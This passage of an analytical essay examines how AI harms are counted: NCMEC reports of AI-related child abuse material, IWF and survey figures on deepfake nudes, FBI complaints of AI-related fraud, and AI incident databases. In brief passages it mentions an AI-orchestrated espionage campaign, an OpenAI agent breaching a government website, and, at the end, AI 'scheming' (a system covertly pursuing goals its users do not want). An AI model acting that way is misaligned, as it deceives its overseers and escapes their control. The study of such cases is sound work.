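In March the categories added up to about 70,000 fewer reports than the total. In the later version they almost match it, and the remaining difference could be rounding. NCMEC gave no reason for the revision, but only the last category changed, so the missing reports were probably ones it could not classify and had left out of the first list. With those reports included, about half of the 400,000 contain no usable information about what AI was used for.

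The largest of the clear categories, the 145,000 reports "without text prompts", is also somewhat unclear. The phrase could mean that the user typed nothing, or that the company left the prompt out of its report. NCMEC writes on its web page that these users "engage or alter" an abuse file, but in the March article that they "alter or manipulate" one. In its annual report, NCMEC added the 145,000 to the 7,000 and the 30,000 to get 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI abuse images. If many of the users in the 145,000 reports only uploaded an existing image to a chatbot, 182,000 is far too high for that description.

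The figure for 2025 could be 1.5 million, 400,000, 182,000 or 7,000, depending on the definition. Only the lowest is limited to people who generated or possessed AI-made abuse images, and it surely misses some cases, because an unknown number of the unclassified reports could belong there.

The earlier figures need correcting too. According to Pfefferkorn, Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024. Amazon says it created that account specifically to report what it found by scanning data for AI projects. If NCMEC counted all of those reports as AI-related, they made up 46% of the 67,000, and part of the increase that DeLaune described to the Senate came from this scanning rather than from AI-generated material, as in the later surge but on a smaller scale.

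Without Amazon's reports, the total would still have risen elevenfold, from about 36,000 in 2024 to 400,000 in 2025. When Bloomberg's investigation came out, the head of the CyberTipline said that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes", and Pfefferkorn concluded that there "never was a massive increase" in AI-generated abuse material. NCMEC's breakdown two months later makes both statements look too reassuring. The official may have been thinking only of reports about training data, but even for those reports, Bloomberg's "handful" from other companies is hard to reconcile with 12,000.

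The elevenfold rise is still poor evidence about offenders, because a few companies could have caused it by reporting more. xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, filed over 135,000 reports in 2025. If NCMEC counted them all as AI-related, xAI alone supplied about a third of the 400,000.

Reporting has since changed again. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* describes an August 2026 update in which NCMEC said that Amazon now has people check its matches before reporting them, and that xAI includes relevant prompts. The 2026 total will therefore probably drop steeply even if offenders use AI more than before. It may still be unclear what the total covers. In June, Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) asked NCMEC to define a "generative AI nexus", its term for a connection with AI, and to count chatbot conversations separately from AI-generated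 images.

### AI-generated files that companies did not flag

Companies also failed to flag files that really were AI-generated. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while companies flagged just over 11,000. Even if the staff agreed with every flag, companies identified only about 7% of the AI-generated files in their reports.

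Companies flagged surprisingly few files, given that Amazon alone had ticked the box hundreds of thousands of times. The most likely explanation is that Amazon sent no files, so it added to the count of reports but not to the count of flagged images.

In the formula R = pN + F, the AI total had a low p, because most AI-generated files arrived without a flag, and a very large F, because most of the entries did not belong in the total. These errors do not cancel out, because they concern different material from different companies. Dividing every NCMEC figure by five in response to the Amazon story would have made the count of AI-generated files less accurate.

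The staff's labels are better evidence than the companies' flags because people trained for the task examined the images. They are not a full count, though, because companies sent 61.8 million files in 2025, many of them duplicates, and NCMEC labelled 14.6 million. The best AI-generated images also look like photographs, so analysts will have missed some and perhaps mistaken some real photographs for AI. The 158,000 figure is a three-year total, so it cannot show whether 2025 was worse than 2024.

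### Analysts and surveys

The charity in the Times article was the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), whose analysts search for abuse images online, assess reports from the public and judge each image under British law. For 2025, IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* counts 491 reports containing 8,029 criminal AI-generated images and videos. That was 14% more images and videos than in 2024, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). NCMEC's AI total rose twenty-two-fold in the same year.

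The overall increase was modest, but the mix of material the analysts found changed greatly. AI-generated videos went from 13 to 3,443, while still images must have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,586. Open-source video models had become widely available, and the IWF thinks offenders may have switched to them. In October 2026 the IWF announced that it had found more AI-generated abuse images in six months than in all of 2025, so the decline in images, if it was real, did not last.

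AI-generated images made up 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The figures in IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* imply a share of about 5% for videos. These shares are more informative than either organisation's raw totals because the same analysts judged both the AI-generated material and the rest. The shares still depend on where the analysts look, as the IWF points out, and a single forum can add hundreds of images. The analysts are also unlikely to see a fake nude that pupils share by phone unless somebody reports it.

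Surveys can reach the children in such pictures. Thorn, an American non-profit that makes software for detecting abuse images, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). One teenager in 17 said somebody else had made a deepfake nude of them, according to Thorn's *Deepfake nudes are a harmful reality for youth*. Only 2% of young people admitted making one. An earlier Thorn survey, described in *Deepfake nudes and young people*, asked 1,040 children aged 9 to 17 whether their friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children, and 11% believed they had. That result is a poor measure of the number of victims, because a whole class can hear about one incident.

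UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) reports on a survey of about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each of 11 countries. Interviewers asked the children whether anyone had turned pictures of them into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some countries, 1 in 25 said yes. UNICEF states that "at least 1.2 million children" disclosed this, but the interviewers spoke to only about 11,000. Researchers estimated the 1.2 million by applying each country's rate to its population of children online.

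The two surveys are not directly comparable because UNICEF asked about the past year, while Thorn reported whether respondents had ever had the experience. Thorn's *2025 youth perspectives on online safety* (2026) also does not show how common the problem has become. Its headline finding, that nearly half of teenagers had experienced some kind of sexual interaction online, counts deepfake nudes together with other kinds of interaction.

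Rare experiences are hard to measure in any survey because a few careless answers can change the result a lot. If the true rate is 2%, and 2% of the children who were not victims say yes by mistake or as a joke, the survey will show about 4%. An undercount is just as plausible, because some children will not tell an interviewer and others don't know that such a picture of them exists.

| Source | What it counted | Period | Result |
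|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC, from companies and the public | Reports with some connection to AI | 2025 | 1.5 million |
| NCMEC, without Amazon's AI division | Reports with some connection to AI | 2025 | 400,000 |
| NCMEC staff | Images and videos judged AI-generated | 2023–2025 | 158,000 |
| IWF analysts | Criminal images and videos judged AI-generated | 2025 | 8,029 |
| NCMEC | Identified victims of AI-generated abuse images | 2024–2025 | More than 275 |
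| UNICEF | Children who say somebody made sexual deepfakes of them | One year, 11 countries | 1.2 million (modelled) |
| Thorn | American teenagers who say the same | Ever | 1 in 17 |

The results differ by a factor of several thousand, but apart from the total inflated by Amazon, they could all be roughly right. Suppose a country has a million teenagers and 1 in 17, or about 59,000, has been the victim of a deepfake nude. In Thorn's survey, 34% of victims had told a parent, so about 20,000 parents would know. If 5% of those parents contacted a hotline and half of them mentioned AI (both figures are invented), the hotline would record 500 cases. The survey estimate would be more than 100 times the hotline count, even if both were accurate.

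Counts of files can overstate the number of people involved. The Times described a Wisconsin man whom prosecutors accused of producing and distributing 13,000 AI-generated images, more than the IWF confirmed from all its sources in 2025. Such images may show no identifiable child, and would then add nothing to a survey of victims. But a single fake nude that a classmate makes and deletes adds a victim to the survey, though it will probably never reach a hotline.

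Children who do ask for help often cannot tell how a picture was made. In Britain, under-18s can ask the IWF and the helpline Childline to get sexual images of them taken down. In the first half of 2026, 420 such reports involved pictures that the children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these may have been made with ordinary editing software. The reports are good evidence that more children are seeking help over faked pictures, but they don't show how much of the increase is due to AI.

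## The FBI's first count of AI-related fraud

Americans who lose money to an online scam can report it to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, published in April 2026, was the first to count complaints that mention AI. IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. It labelled 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%) "AI related", with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). The average loss was about $40,000 for these complaints, compared with $21,000 for all complaints.

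The average loss was about twice as high in the AI complaints as in all complaints, but most of the difference comes from the mix of crimes. It therefore doesn't show that AI makes a fraud twice as costly. Investment fraud is far more expensive than most other types, and it made up 19% of the AI complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Without it, the averages are close, at $14,500 for the AI complaints and $13,100 for all complaints. If investment fraud had made up 7% of the AI complaints as well, their average loss would have been about $24,000.

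The average loss in investment complaints that mention AI is $145,000, compared with $118,500 in all investment complaints. AI may have made those scams more persuasive, but people who lose more probably also write longer complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

### How a complaint gets the label

IC3 gives a complaint a crime type, such as extortion, and can add "descriptors". The FBI defines a descriptor as something that "relates to the medium or tool used to facilitate crime", which suggests that the AI label is for crimes committed with AI. But the label's own definition is much looser: "Information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)." Like NCMEC's checkbox, the label therefore covers very different events. A complaint could qualify because the victim saw a deepfake video, suspected that a caller's voice was cloned, or was offered shares in an imaginary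 AI company. IC3's analysts review complaints "as appropriate", but the FBI describes no check on whether anyone had used AI.

Some journalists distinguished complaints that mention AI from confirmed AI fraud. Despite its headline, PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* correctly refers in its first sentence to complaints that "contained references to" AI. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, $632 million of investment losses "was confirmed to be AI-assisted fraud", but nobody had confirmed it.

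The FBI's tables are also inconsistent. Each complaint has only one crime type, and analysts can add a descriptor only after choosing the type, so the AI complaints listed by type should add up to 22,364. They add up to 13,496, with losses of $799 million, and the FBI doesn't explain what happened to the other 8,868. Its main table has a smaller gap, with 24% of all complaints missing from the list of types, compared with 40% of the AI complaints.

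The FBI also gives two different counts of complaints that mention both AI and cryptocurrency. The AI section lists 7,623, with losses of $659 million, while the cryptocurrency section lists 8,712, with losses of $742 million. The FBI warns that its statistics are a snapshot and may change, so it may have drawn up the two tables on different days. Whatever the reason, the totals are much less exact than reporting them to the dollar suggests.

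IC3 did not use the label before 2025, so the data can't show a trend yet. The 2026 count may well be higher, but part of any increase will come from victims who have since heard about voice cloning and think to mention it.

### Victims who cannot tell, and AI as bait

The share of complaints that mention AI varies widely between crimes.

| Crime type | Complaints in 2025 | Mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
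| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Harassment and stalking | 21,557 | 763 | 3.5% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% |
| Fake technical support | 47,794 | 574 | 1.2% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | 0.4% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |

Phishing ranks last, although writing a convincing message is one of the easiest things to do with a chatbot. This is probably because the recipient sees only the finished message. The same applies to business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier and asks for a payment. For these crimes, the share probably reflects what victims notice more than what criminals do. The 16 ransomware complaints don't refute MIT's withdrawn 80% figure, because a company that finds its files locked cannot see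 how the attackers wrote their software.

The age breakdown is consistent with this. People aged 60 and over mention AI in only 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.7% for under-18s. Criminals may use AI less against older people, or older people may be less likely to suspect it. The two groups also report different crimes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Investment fraud, at the top of the table, has the opposite problem. It accounts for $632 million of the $893 million, or 71%. The FBI describes AI as a tool in these scams, which fraudsters use to hold thousands of conversations at once or to produce videos of celebrities endorsing a scheme. But fraudsters also pretend to sell AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, has found that scammers sometimes tie an investment to a trending topic such as AI, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Scams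 declined in 2024, except for seniors*. The FTC has also taken companies to court for exaggerating what their AI products could earn, as it told Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). Someone who puts $50,000 into a fake "AI trading" platform will naturally mention AI in the complaint, even if the fraudsters never used an AI model.

The published figures don't show whether scammers used AI to carry out the fraud or used the promise of AI to attract victims, and one scam can involve both. The FBI could roughly estimate how common each is by having analysts read a few hundred of the 4,356 investment complaints. Until it does, the AI label is least reliable for investment fraud, which accounts for most of the money lost.

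Many victims probably fail to notice AI's part in a scam, but the FBI's figures don't show this. The FBI treats the gap between AI-related losses and the more than $8 billion lost to all investment scams as proof. That gap would be just as large if the other scammers had not used AI. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the scammers' accounts with AI companies.

### How many victims complain

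IC3 also never hears from most victims. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) analysed three surveys that the FTC sponsored between 2005 and 2017. About 45% of victims complained to someone other than family and friends, most often the seller. Fewer than 3% complained to any government body, including the local police, and fewer than 1% to a state or federal agency. Complaint rates also varied by type of fraud. About 20% of debt-relief fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a private complaints service), compared with under 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product.

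Most of the frauds in those surveys were small, with a median loss of $100 in 2017, so the reporting rates may not apply to large losses, such as a house deposit. Other surveys found higher rates. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) cites a 2017 Bureau of Justice Statistics survey, in which 14% of fraud victims had reported the crime to the authorities, and an April 2025 Pew Research Center poll, in which 26% of those who had lost money online had contacted law enforcement. A 2025 survey by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance found a rate of about 10%. The rate for IC3 may be lower than any of these, since a victim who tells the local police may not tell the FBI.

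To avoid relying on memory, as surveys do, the economist Devesh Raval compared the victims in FTC court cases with the people who had complained about the same companies, and found "severe selection in who chooses to complain". The FTC (2025) cites results from nine such cases, in which 2.0% of victims had complained when the average loss was under $1,000 and 6.7% when it was higher.

The FTC then used these rates to estimate how much Americans lost to all kinds of fraud in 2024. People had reported $154 million in losses of under $1,000 each, and $12.6 billion in larger ones. Dividing each amount by its reporting rate gives

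$154 million / 0.02 + $12.6 billion / 0.067 ≈ $196 billion

But none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, and losses of that size made up 93% of the reported money. If everyone who lost that much had complained, the total would be only $31.3 billion. The higher estimate is about six times as large because it assumes a reporting rate for these losses that nobody has measured. The FTC explained this in its 2025 report, but when it discussed under-reporting in its testimony to Congress the following March, it gave only the higher figure, as what the cost "could be".

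The same uncertainty affects the AI count, which also consists largely of big losses. Actual losses would be $13.3 billion if complaints capture 6.7% of the money lost in such cases, but close to the reported $893 million if they capture nearly all of it.

In a July update, the Consumer Federation of America estimated the "true" cost of AI-enabled crime at $6.3 billion. It multiplied the FBI's figure of $893 million by 7.1 (1 divided by the 14% reporting rate). The Federation, which campaigns for tougher rules on online platforms, calls this estimate conservative because some studies have found lower reporting rates. But it acknowledged in March that 14% is a share of incidents, not dollars, and that victims may be more likely to report large losses, which would make the multiplier too high. Multiplying also magnifies any mistakes in the labels. If half of the $893 million came from scams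 that only used AI as bait, about $3.2 billion of the $6.3 billion would not involve criminals using AI.

The press release also counted AI-enabled fraud twice. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) announced that Americans had lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes, and that AI-enabled fraud had "added another $6.3 billion". The $148.2 billion already included losses from the AI complaints, because IC3 adds the AI label to complaints it also counts under categories such as investment fraud and extortion.

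The FTC's complaint database recorded $7.9 billion in investment scam losses for 2025, close to the FBI's $8.6 billion. But the database includes some of IC3's complaints, so it isn't an independent check on the FBI's totals.

### Worst-case bounds

A subheading in SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a trade press article, calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That would be true if every labelled complaint involved AI. To avoid relying on that assumption or on a multiplier, an analyst can start by working out the lowest and highest figures consistent with the data. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, credit the economist Charles Manski with this approach, known as partial identification.

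Let L be the labelled losses and U the unlabelled ones. Let v be the share of L that really involved AI, and u the share of U that did. The true AI-related loss among reported crimes is then

A = vL + uU

Here L is $0.893 billion and U is $19.984 billion. If all the labels are right, v is 1. Since u could be anything from 0 to 1, A then lies between L and L + U, or between $0.893 billion and $20.877 billion. These worst-case bounds run from 4.3% to 100% of reported losses. If the labels could also be wrong, the lower bound falls to zero.

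The range is too wide to be of much use to an insurer, but it shows that the most important missing fact is u, the share of unlabelled losses in which AI played a part. U is 22 times as large as L, so if u were just 4.5%, the hidden amount would equal everything the FBI labelled. Even if AI was only bait in all $632 million of the labelled investment losses, a u of 3.2% would make up for excluding them. AI writing tools are so cheap and common that u is probably higher than that, which would put the true figure for reported crimes above $893 million. The complaints cannot confirm this judgement about u.

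An audit would narrow the bounds a great deal. Suppose the FBI drew 1,000 of the unlabelled dollars at random and investigated the complaint behind each one. (Drawing dollars instead of complaints weights each complaint by the size of its loss.) In this example, which uses invented figures, investigators find evidence of AI for 8% of the dollars, rule it out for 62%, and cannot tell for the remaining 30%. The share u then lies between 8% and 38%, depending on how much of the unclear 30% involved AI. In a second audit, of the labelled losses and also with invented figures, investigators confirm AI for 50% of the dollars, rule it out for 20%, and cannot tell for 30%.

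| What the analyst assumes or knows | Lowest AI loss | Highest AI loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about either group | $0 | $20.9 billion |
| All the labels are right | $0.9 billion | $20.9 billion |
| All the labels are right, plus an audit of unlabelled losses | $2.5 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Audits of both groups | $2.0 billion | $8.3 billion |

The audit of unlabelled losses cuts the width of the range from $20 billion to $6 billion. Random error in a sample of 1,000 would widen it slightly, to between about $2.2 billion and $9.1 billion. A larger sample would remove most of that extra width but would not help with the 30% that investigators could not classify. They would need better evidence to classify those, such as call recordings or the scammers' computers.

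Checking the labels barely changes the range, because the labelled losses are small by comparison. It would still be worth doing for anyone using the $893 million figure itself, for example to compare 2025 with 2026.

These bounds cover only crimes that victims reported to IC3. If the Consumer Federation's multiplier were right, the upper worst-case bound would rise from $20.9 billion to $148 billion. The bounds also measure losses from crimes that involved AI, not the additional losses AI caused.

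### Deloitte's $40 billion

Before the FBI published its count, people who wanted a number for AI fraud often used a forecast. In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte predicted that generative AI could help push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. It gave the growth rate as 32% a year, although four years at that rate would produce about $37 billion.

Deloitte counted 26 types of crime that IC3 tracks. Its staff gave each type a "generative AI fraud risk" score and assigned expected growth rates under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios, relying on historical trends and their own professional experience. The article does not list the scores or growth rates for each type, so outsiders cannot check them. It advises banks to invest more in fighting fraud and to work with outside technology providers. Deloitte advises banks, so it may benefit if they follow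 this recommendation.

The main problem with the forecast is its starting figure. IC3's total for all crimes in 2023 was $12.5 billion, so Deloitte's $12.3 billion must cover nearly all the losses victims reported that year, whether or not AI was involved. The forecast makes more sense as a prediction that AI will help push total fraud losses to $40 billion.

Read that way, the forecast has held up fairly well so far. Growth of 32% a year from $12.3 billion gives $21.4 billion for 2025, and victims reported $20.9 billion. The conservative scenario, which Biometric Update, a trade news site, puts at about $22 billion by 2027, already looks too low. But a correct total would not show that AI caused the growth. Losses reported to IC3 rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or 57% a year, and ChatGPT only came out at the end of that period. From 2022 to 2025, losses rose 27%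 a year. Someone who extended the earlier trend without considering AI would have predicted even larger losses.

Deloitte's more specific forecast is doing worse. It estimated that email fraud involving generative AI could cost about $11.5 billion by 2027 in the aggressive scenario. Business email compromise of every kind cost $2.7 billion in 2022 and $3.0 billion in 2025, so even if AI were involved in every case, losses would have to nearly quadruple in two years to reach that figure. Victims mentioned AI in cases worth $30 million. That number is surely too low, for the reasons already given, but total losses have grown slowly, and they include cases where nobody recognised AI.

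Companies that sell protection against deepfakes have since presented the forecast as a measurement. DuckDuckGoose's *Deepfake Scams Are Reshaping Financial Crime* states that "deepfake-enabled financial crime" is growing by 32% a year, "up from $12.3 billion in 2023". That would attribute almost all the online crime losses Americans reported in 2023 to deepfakes. It also reports that 25.9% of financial institutions have experienced deepfake fraud, but a bank that lost nothing to a single fake call could count the same as one that lost millions.

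The $40 billion is far more likely if it means total losses reported to IC3 than if it means losses in complaints that mention AI. Total losses would have to almost double between 2025 and 2027, and they would reach $33 billion if they kept growing at the latest year's rate of 26%. Losses in complaints that mention AI would have to grow 45-fold over the same period.

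## What AI incident databases count

The FBI counts only crime and NCMEC counts only the exploitation of children, so people who want a figure for all AI harms usually turn to an incident database. In mid-November 2026, the newest entry in the AI Incident Database (AIID) was number 1828, while the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 entries. Neither number measures how often AI harms people. The OECD searches far more news than the AIID, but much of the tenfold gap comes from what each project counts as an event.

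### How the four main databases work

The AIID belongs to an American non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. They look for "an alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). Inclusion therefore doesn't mean that the editors have confirmed the harm, and most incident titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". The editors group all reports about the same incident under one number. In 2024 the database had more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident.

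The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to find and classify AI incidents in the news. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process as of September 2025. A news aggregator called Event Registry groups articles about the same event and tags those that concern AI. A small OpenAI model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, which caused harm, or hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. It then labels each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. Another model compares the event with the ten most similar entries and either merges it with one of them or keeps it separate. The OECD does not verify the news reports.

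AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also relies on human editors. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIAAIC has collected over 2,000 incidents.

MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to classify the incidents reported in the AIID by type and severity of harm. It collects no data of its own, so an analyst who cites it alongside the AIID is citing the same data twice. MIT warns that the underlying reports are voluntary and that any trends are only indicative. Time magazine and the 2026 World Disasters Report have both used the results, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

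| Database | Who selects the entries | What qualifies | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Editors, from submissions and their own research | Alleged harms and near misses | Up to 1,828 |
| AIAAIC | Editors | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Over 2,000 |
| OECD monitor | Language models, from news articles | Harms, and events that could lead to harm | About 18,935 |
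| MIT tracker | Nobody; it reclassifies the AIID's entries | As for the AIID | No separate total |

### Why editors and software reach different totals

The OECD's total was 17,629 entries in mid-September 2026, and it grew by about 23 a day over the next eight weeks. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AIID added 148 incidents between May and July, or 1.6 a day.

The OECD's definition is broad, and each entry adds one to the total. Of sixteen entries from 9 and 10 November, six are hazards, including a German official's forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years, Norway's limits on new data centres, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components. The ten incidents include the conviction of a man in Britain who used ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid, and a survey about American workers whose employers replaced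 them with AI and later asked them back.

The labels can also understate harm. According to one summary, hackers in Hyderabad were using AI agents, "resulting in significant financial fraud", but the model labelled the event a hazard on the grounds that no harm had occurred.

When an event returns to the news, the monitor can also count it again. Its software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. On 10 November, the monitor listed Australia's plan for an AI regulator as an incident because the plan followed an OpenAI agent's breach of a government website in June. If the breach already had an entry, the monitor has counted it twice.

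Allmendinger and colleagues had to clean up the OECD monitor's entries before they could compare AI incidents with company filings. They checked whether harm had occurred and whether AI had contributed to it, and merged duplicates across databases. This left 6,129 incidents that were in neither of the human-edited databases, the AIID and AIAAIC. If they started from the monitor's full list, only about a third of its entries remained. But the AIID and AIAAIC together supplied just 2,872 incidents, so the monitor's software does find many harms that editors miss.

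Editors avoid most of the software's mistakes, but their totals depend on what they have time to look for. Of the AIID's 148 new incidents, 15 concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Fourteen of these are among the 25 incidents in the category for political manipulation. Atherton, one of the database's editors, noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and then searched back through the local press. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency.

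The same batch shows how long the AIID's disclosure lag can be. Only 28 of its first 100 incidents took place in the three months when the editors added them, and 40 date from before 2026. A chart based on when entries were added would therefore show a burst of harm in mid-2026, even though some of it happened years earlier. Using incident dates would avoid this problem but undercount the latest months.

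Neither method settles what counts as one incident. The AIID has a single incident for a romance scam ring that Taiwanese prosecutors accuse of using voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least NT$900 million (about $28 million). It has two incidents for two delivery robots that crashed into bus shelters in Chicago. Paeth and colleagues describe the same difficulty with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal has no clear start or end, and the editors could treat it as one incident or as a separate incident for every family.

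### Surveys and threat reports listed as incidents

In March 2024 Keeper Security, a security company, published a survey of more than 800 IT leaders. The OECD's monitor recorded the survey as a single AI incident, titled *AI-Powered Cyber Attacks Cause Real-World Harm and Challenge IT Defenses Globally*. According to the summary, 51% of respondents had experienced AI-powered attacks and 73% reported financial loss or disruption. If both percentages refer to all respondents, at least 22% reported loss or disruption but had not experienced an AI-powered attack. The entry still presents the losses as harm from AI.

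The entry is based on eight news articles about the survey. The model labelled seven of them as incidents and one as background information that described no specific event. The background label was right, but the entry was classified by the majority label. Two of the seven articles, on the websites Cryptopolitan and CryptoRank, have the same headline, so apparently one article was republished and counted twice.

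Two later entries have similar origins. The OECD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Target Autonomous AI Agents and Enterprises*, from August 2025, summarises the security company CrowdStrike's 2025 Threat Hunting Report. The model's rationale was that attackers' use of AI "implies" harm. The OECD's *AI-Driven Cyber Attacks Surge Globally, Increasing Harm to Organizations*, from January 2026, reports that organisations faced a record 1,968 cyber attacks a week, up 70% since 2023. That figure covers cyber attacks in general, and the entry includes no estimate of how many involved AI.

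If the OECD's database repeats a claim from a security company's report, a forecaster who finds the claim in both still has only one source, a problem known as circular reporting. The OECD does note, though, that the database's entries do not represent its official views.

A few such entries would hardly change a total of 18,935, but it is unclear how many there are. Reading 200 random entries would be enough to estimate the share of such entries to within about seven percentage points.

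The AIID handled the GTG-1002 hacking campaign better. It lists the campaign as one incident, number 1263, with 34 reports. One of these, AI News' *Anthropic details cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI* (2025), relays Anthropic's account. Another, Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), quotes a security specialist, Dan Tentler, who refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things "that nobody else can". His criticism is useful, but he had no separate evidence about the break-ins, and both articles depend on what Anthropic published.

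The story counts as one incident but 34 reports, more than eight times the database's average per incident in 2024. The report count measures how interesting journalists found the story. An article that doubts the claim adds as much to the count as one that repeats it, while a serious injury covered only by a local newspaper adds a single report.

### Why a rising line is hard to interpret

The AIID's numbering implies that its editors added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, close to the 108 in Atherton's roundup for the previous three months. They added 148 between May and July, and the 15 Kosovo entries account for more than a third of that increase of 39.

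Even without such clusters, a rising count can have several causes. Let E be the amount of AI use, h the number of harms per unit of use, and p the share of harms that reach the database. Leaving aside entries that don't belong, the recorded count is

R = E × h × p

If the incident count R doubles, people may be using AI twice as much, AI may have become twice as harmful, or journalists may be covering twice as large a share of the harm. The count alone is not enough to tell which.

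*Underwriting the Agent Economy* tries to adjust incident counts for growth in AI use. Between 2023 and 2025, AIID incidents involving generative or frontier AI roughly doubled, while companies' spending on access to AI models grew 25-fold. Incidents per dollar fell to 8.7% of their starting level. A broader index, which adds lawsuits and AI companies' own disclosures, doubled each year while AI use grew about 4.5-fold a year. The paper interprets these trends as a sign that AI is becoming more reliable per unit of use, but does not estimate an absolute rate.

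The figures support that conclusion only if p, the share of harms that reach the AIID, stayed about the same. If p had halved, harm per dollar would have fallen to about 17% of its starting level instead of 8.7%. If p had dropped to 8.7% of its starting level, harm per dollar would not have changed. The insurance blueprint itself suggests that under-reporting is growing as AI becomes routine, and that this outweighs the effect of greater public attention. The trend also has only three annual data points, and spending is a rough measure of use because prices change.

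The OECD states on its website that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share isn't a rate of harm, because more articles about AI companies' stock prices would lower it. An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, uses the data more suitably by measuring attention, which is what the OECD's monitor records. It sorts the entries into 14 themes and tracks which ones gain or lose coverage relative to the others.

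### Studies that use the entries, and one that avoids them

Researchers can use an incident database to test another source without knowing the rate of harm. Allmendinger and colleagues did this by matching incidents to 18,229 filings by 328 companies. They found that half of the 1,901 matched incidents belonged to a type of risk the company never disclosed, but this result depends on the mix of incidents in the databases. The contrast between system failures and harms to society is more robust. Companies had warned in advance of 1% of harms to society, but would have appeared to warn of 29% by chance. The researchers estimated the chance figure by shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents 1,000 times.

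The undisclosed share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The drop may be due more to the breadth of companies' warnings than to their candour, because few filings mention the incident itself. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents, so the results mostly reflect those companies.

The study lists five limitations. Media coverage over-represents large, English-speaking companies. The data exclude private companies, including OpenAI, which has more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. A match shows only that a filing mentioned the type of risk, and the study could not measure what an incident cost the company. Language models did most of the labelling, though their labels agreed closely with a human coder's on a sample of 100 incidents.

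*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* depends even more heavily on the OECD's monitor. Of its 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 came from the monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. Two researchers labelled each incident by type of harm and main cause. They attributed 59% to how people or institutions deployed or governed the AI system, and only 15% to a technical failure of the model. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* concludes that testing models is not enough to protect children.

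That is plausible, but the percentages support it only weakly. The two researchers' agreement on causes was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the study calls those findings provisional. News reports seldom contain the technical detail that would reveal a fault in a model, which could make such faults look rarer than they are. The researchers assigned each incident only one main cause, and one product can generate many incidents. The sources are mostly in English, and the researchers did not record the country.

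According to the study, its counts do not show how common the harms are. It found 447 incidents of sexualisation or sexual exploitation over more than a decade, while UNICEF estimated from surveys that sexual deepfakes alone had 1.2 million child victims in 11 countries in a single year. One incident can have many victims, but hardly enough to explain such a large difference.

Some harms almost never make the news. One example is "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers do not want. Most cases so far are technical and have caused no deaths, so journalists have little reason to cover them. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, searched posts on X for cases instead.

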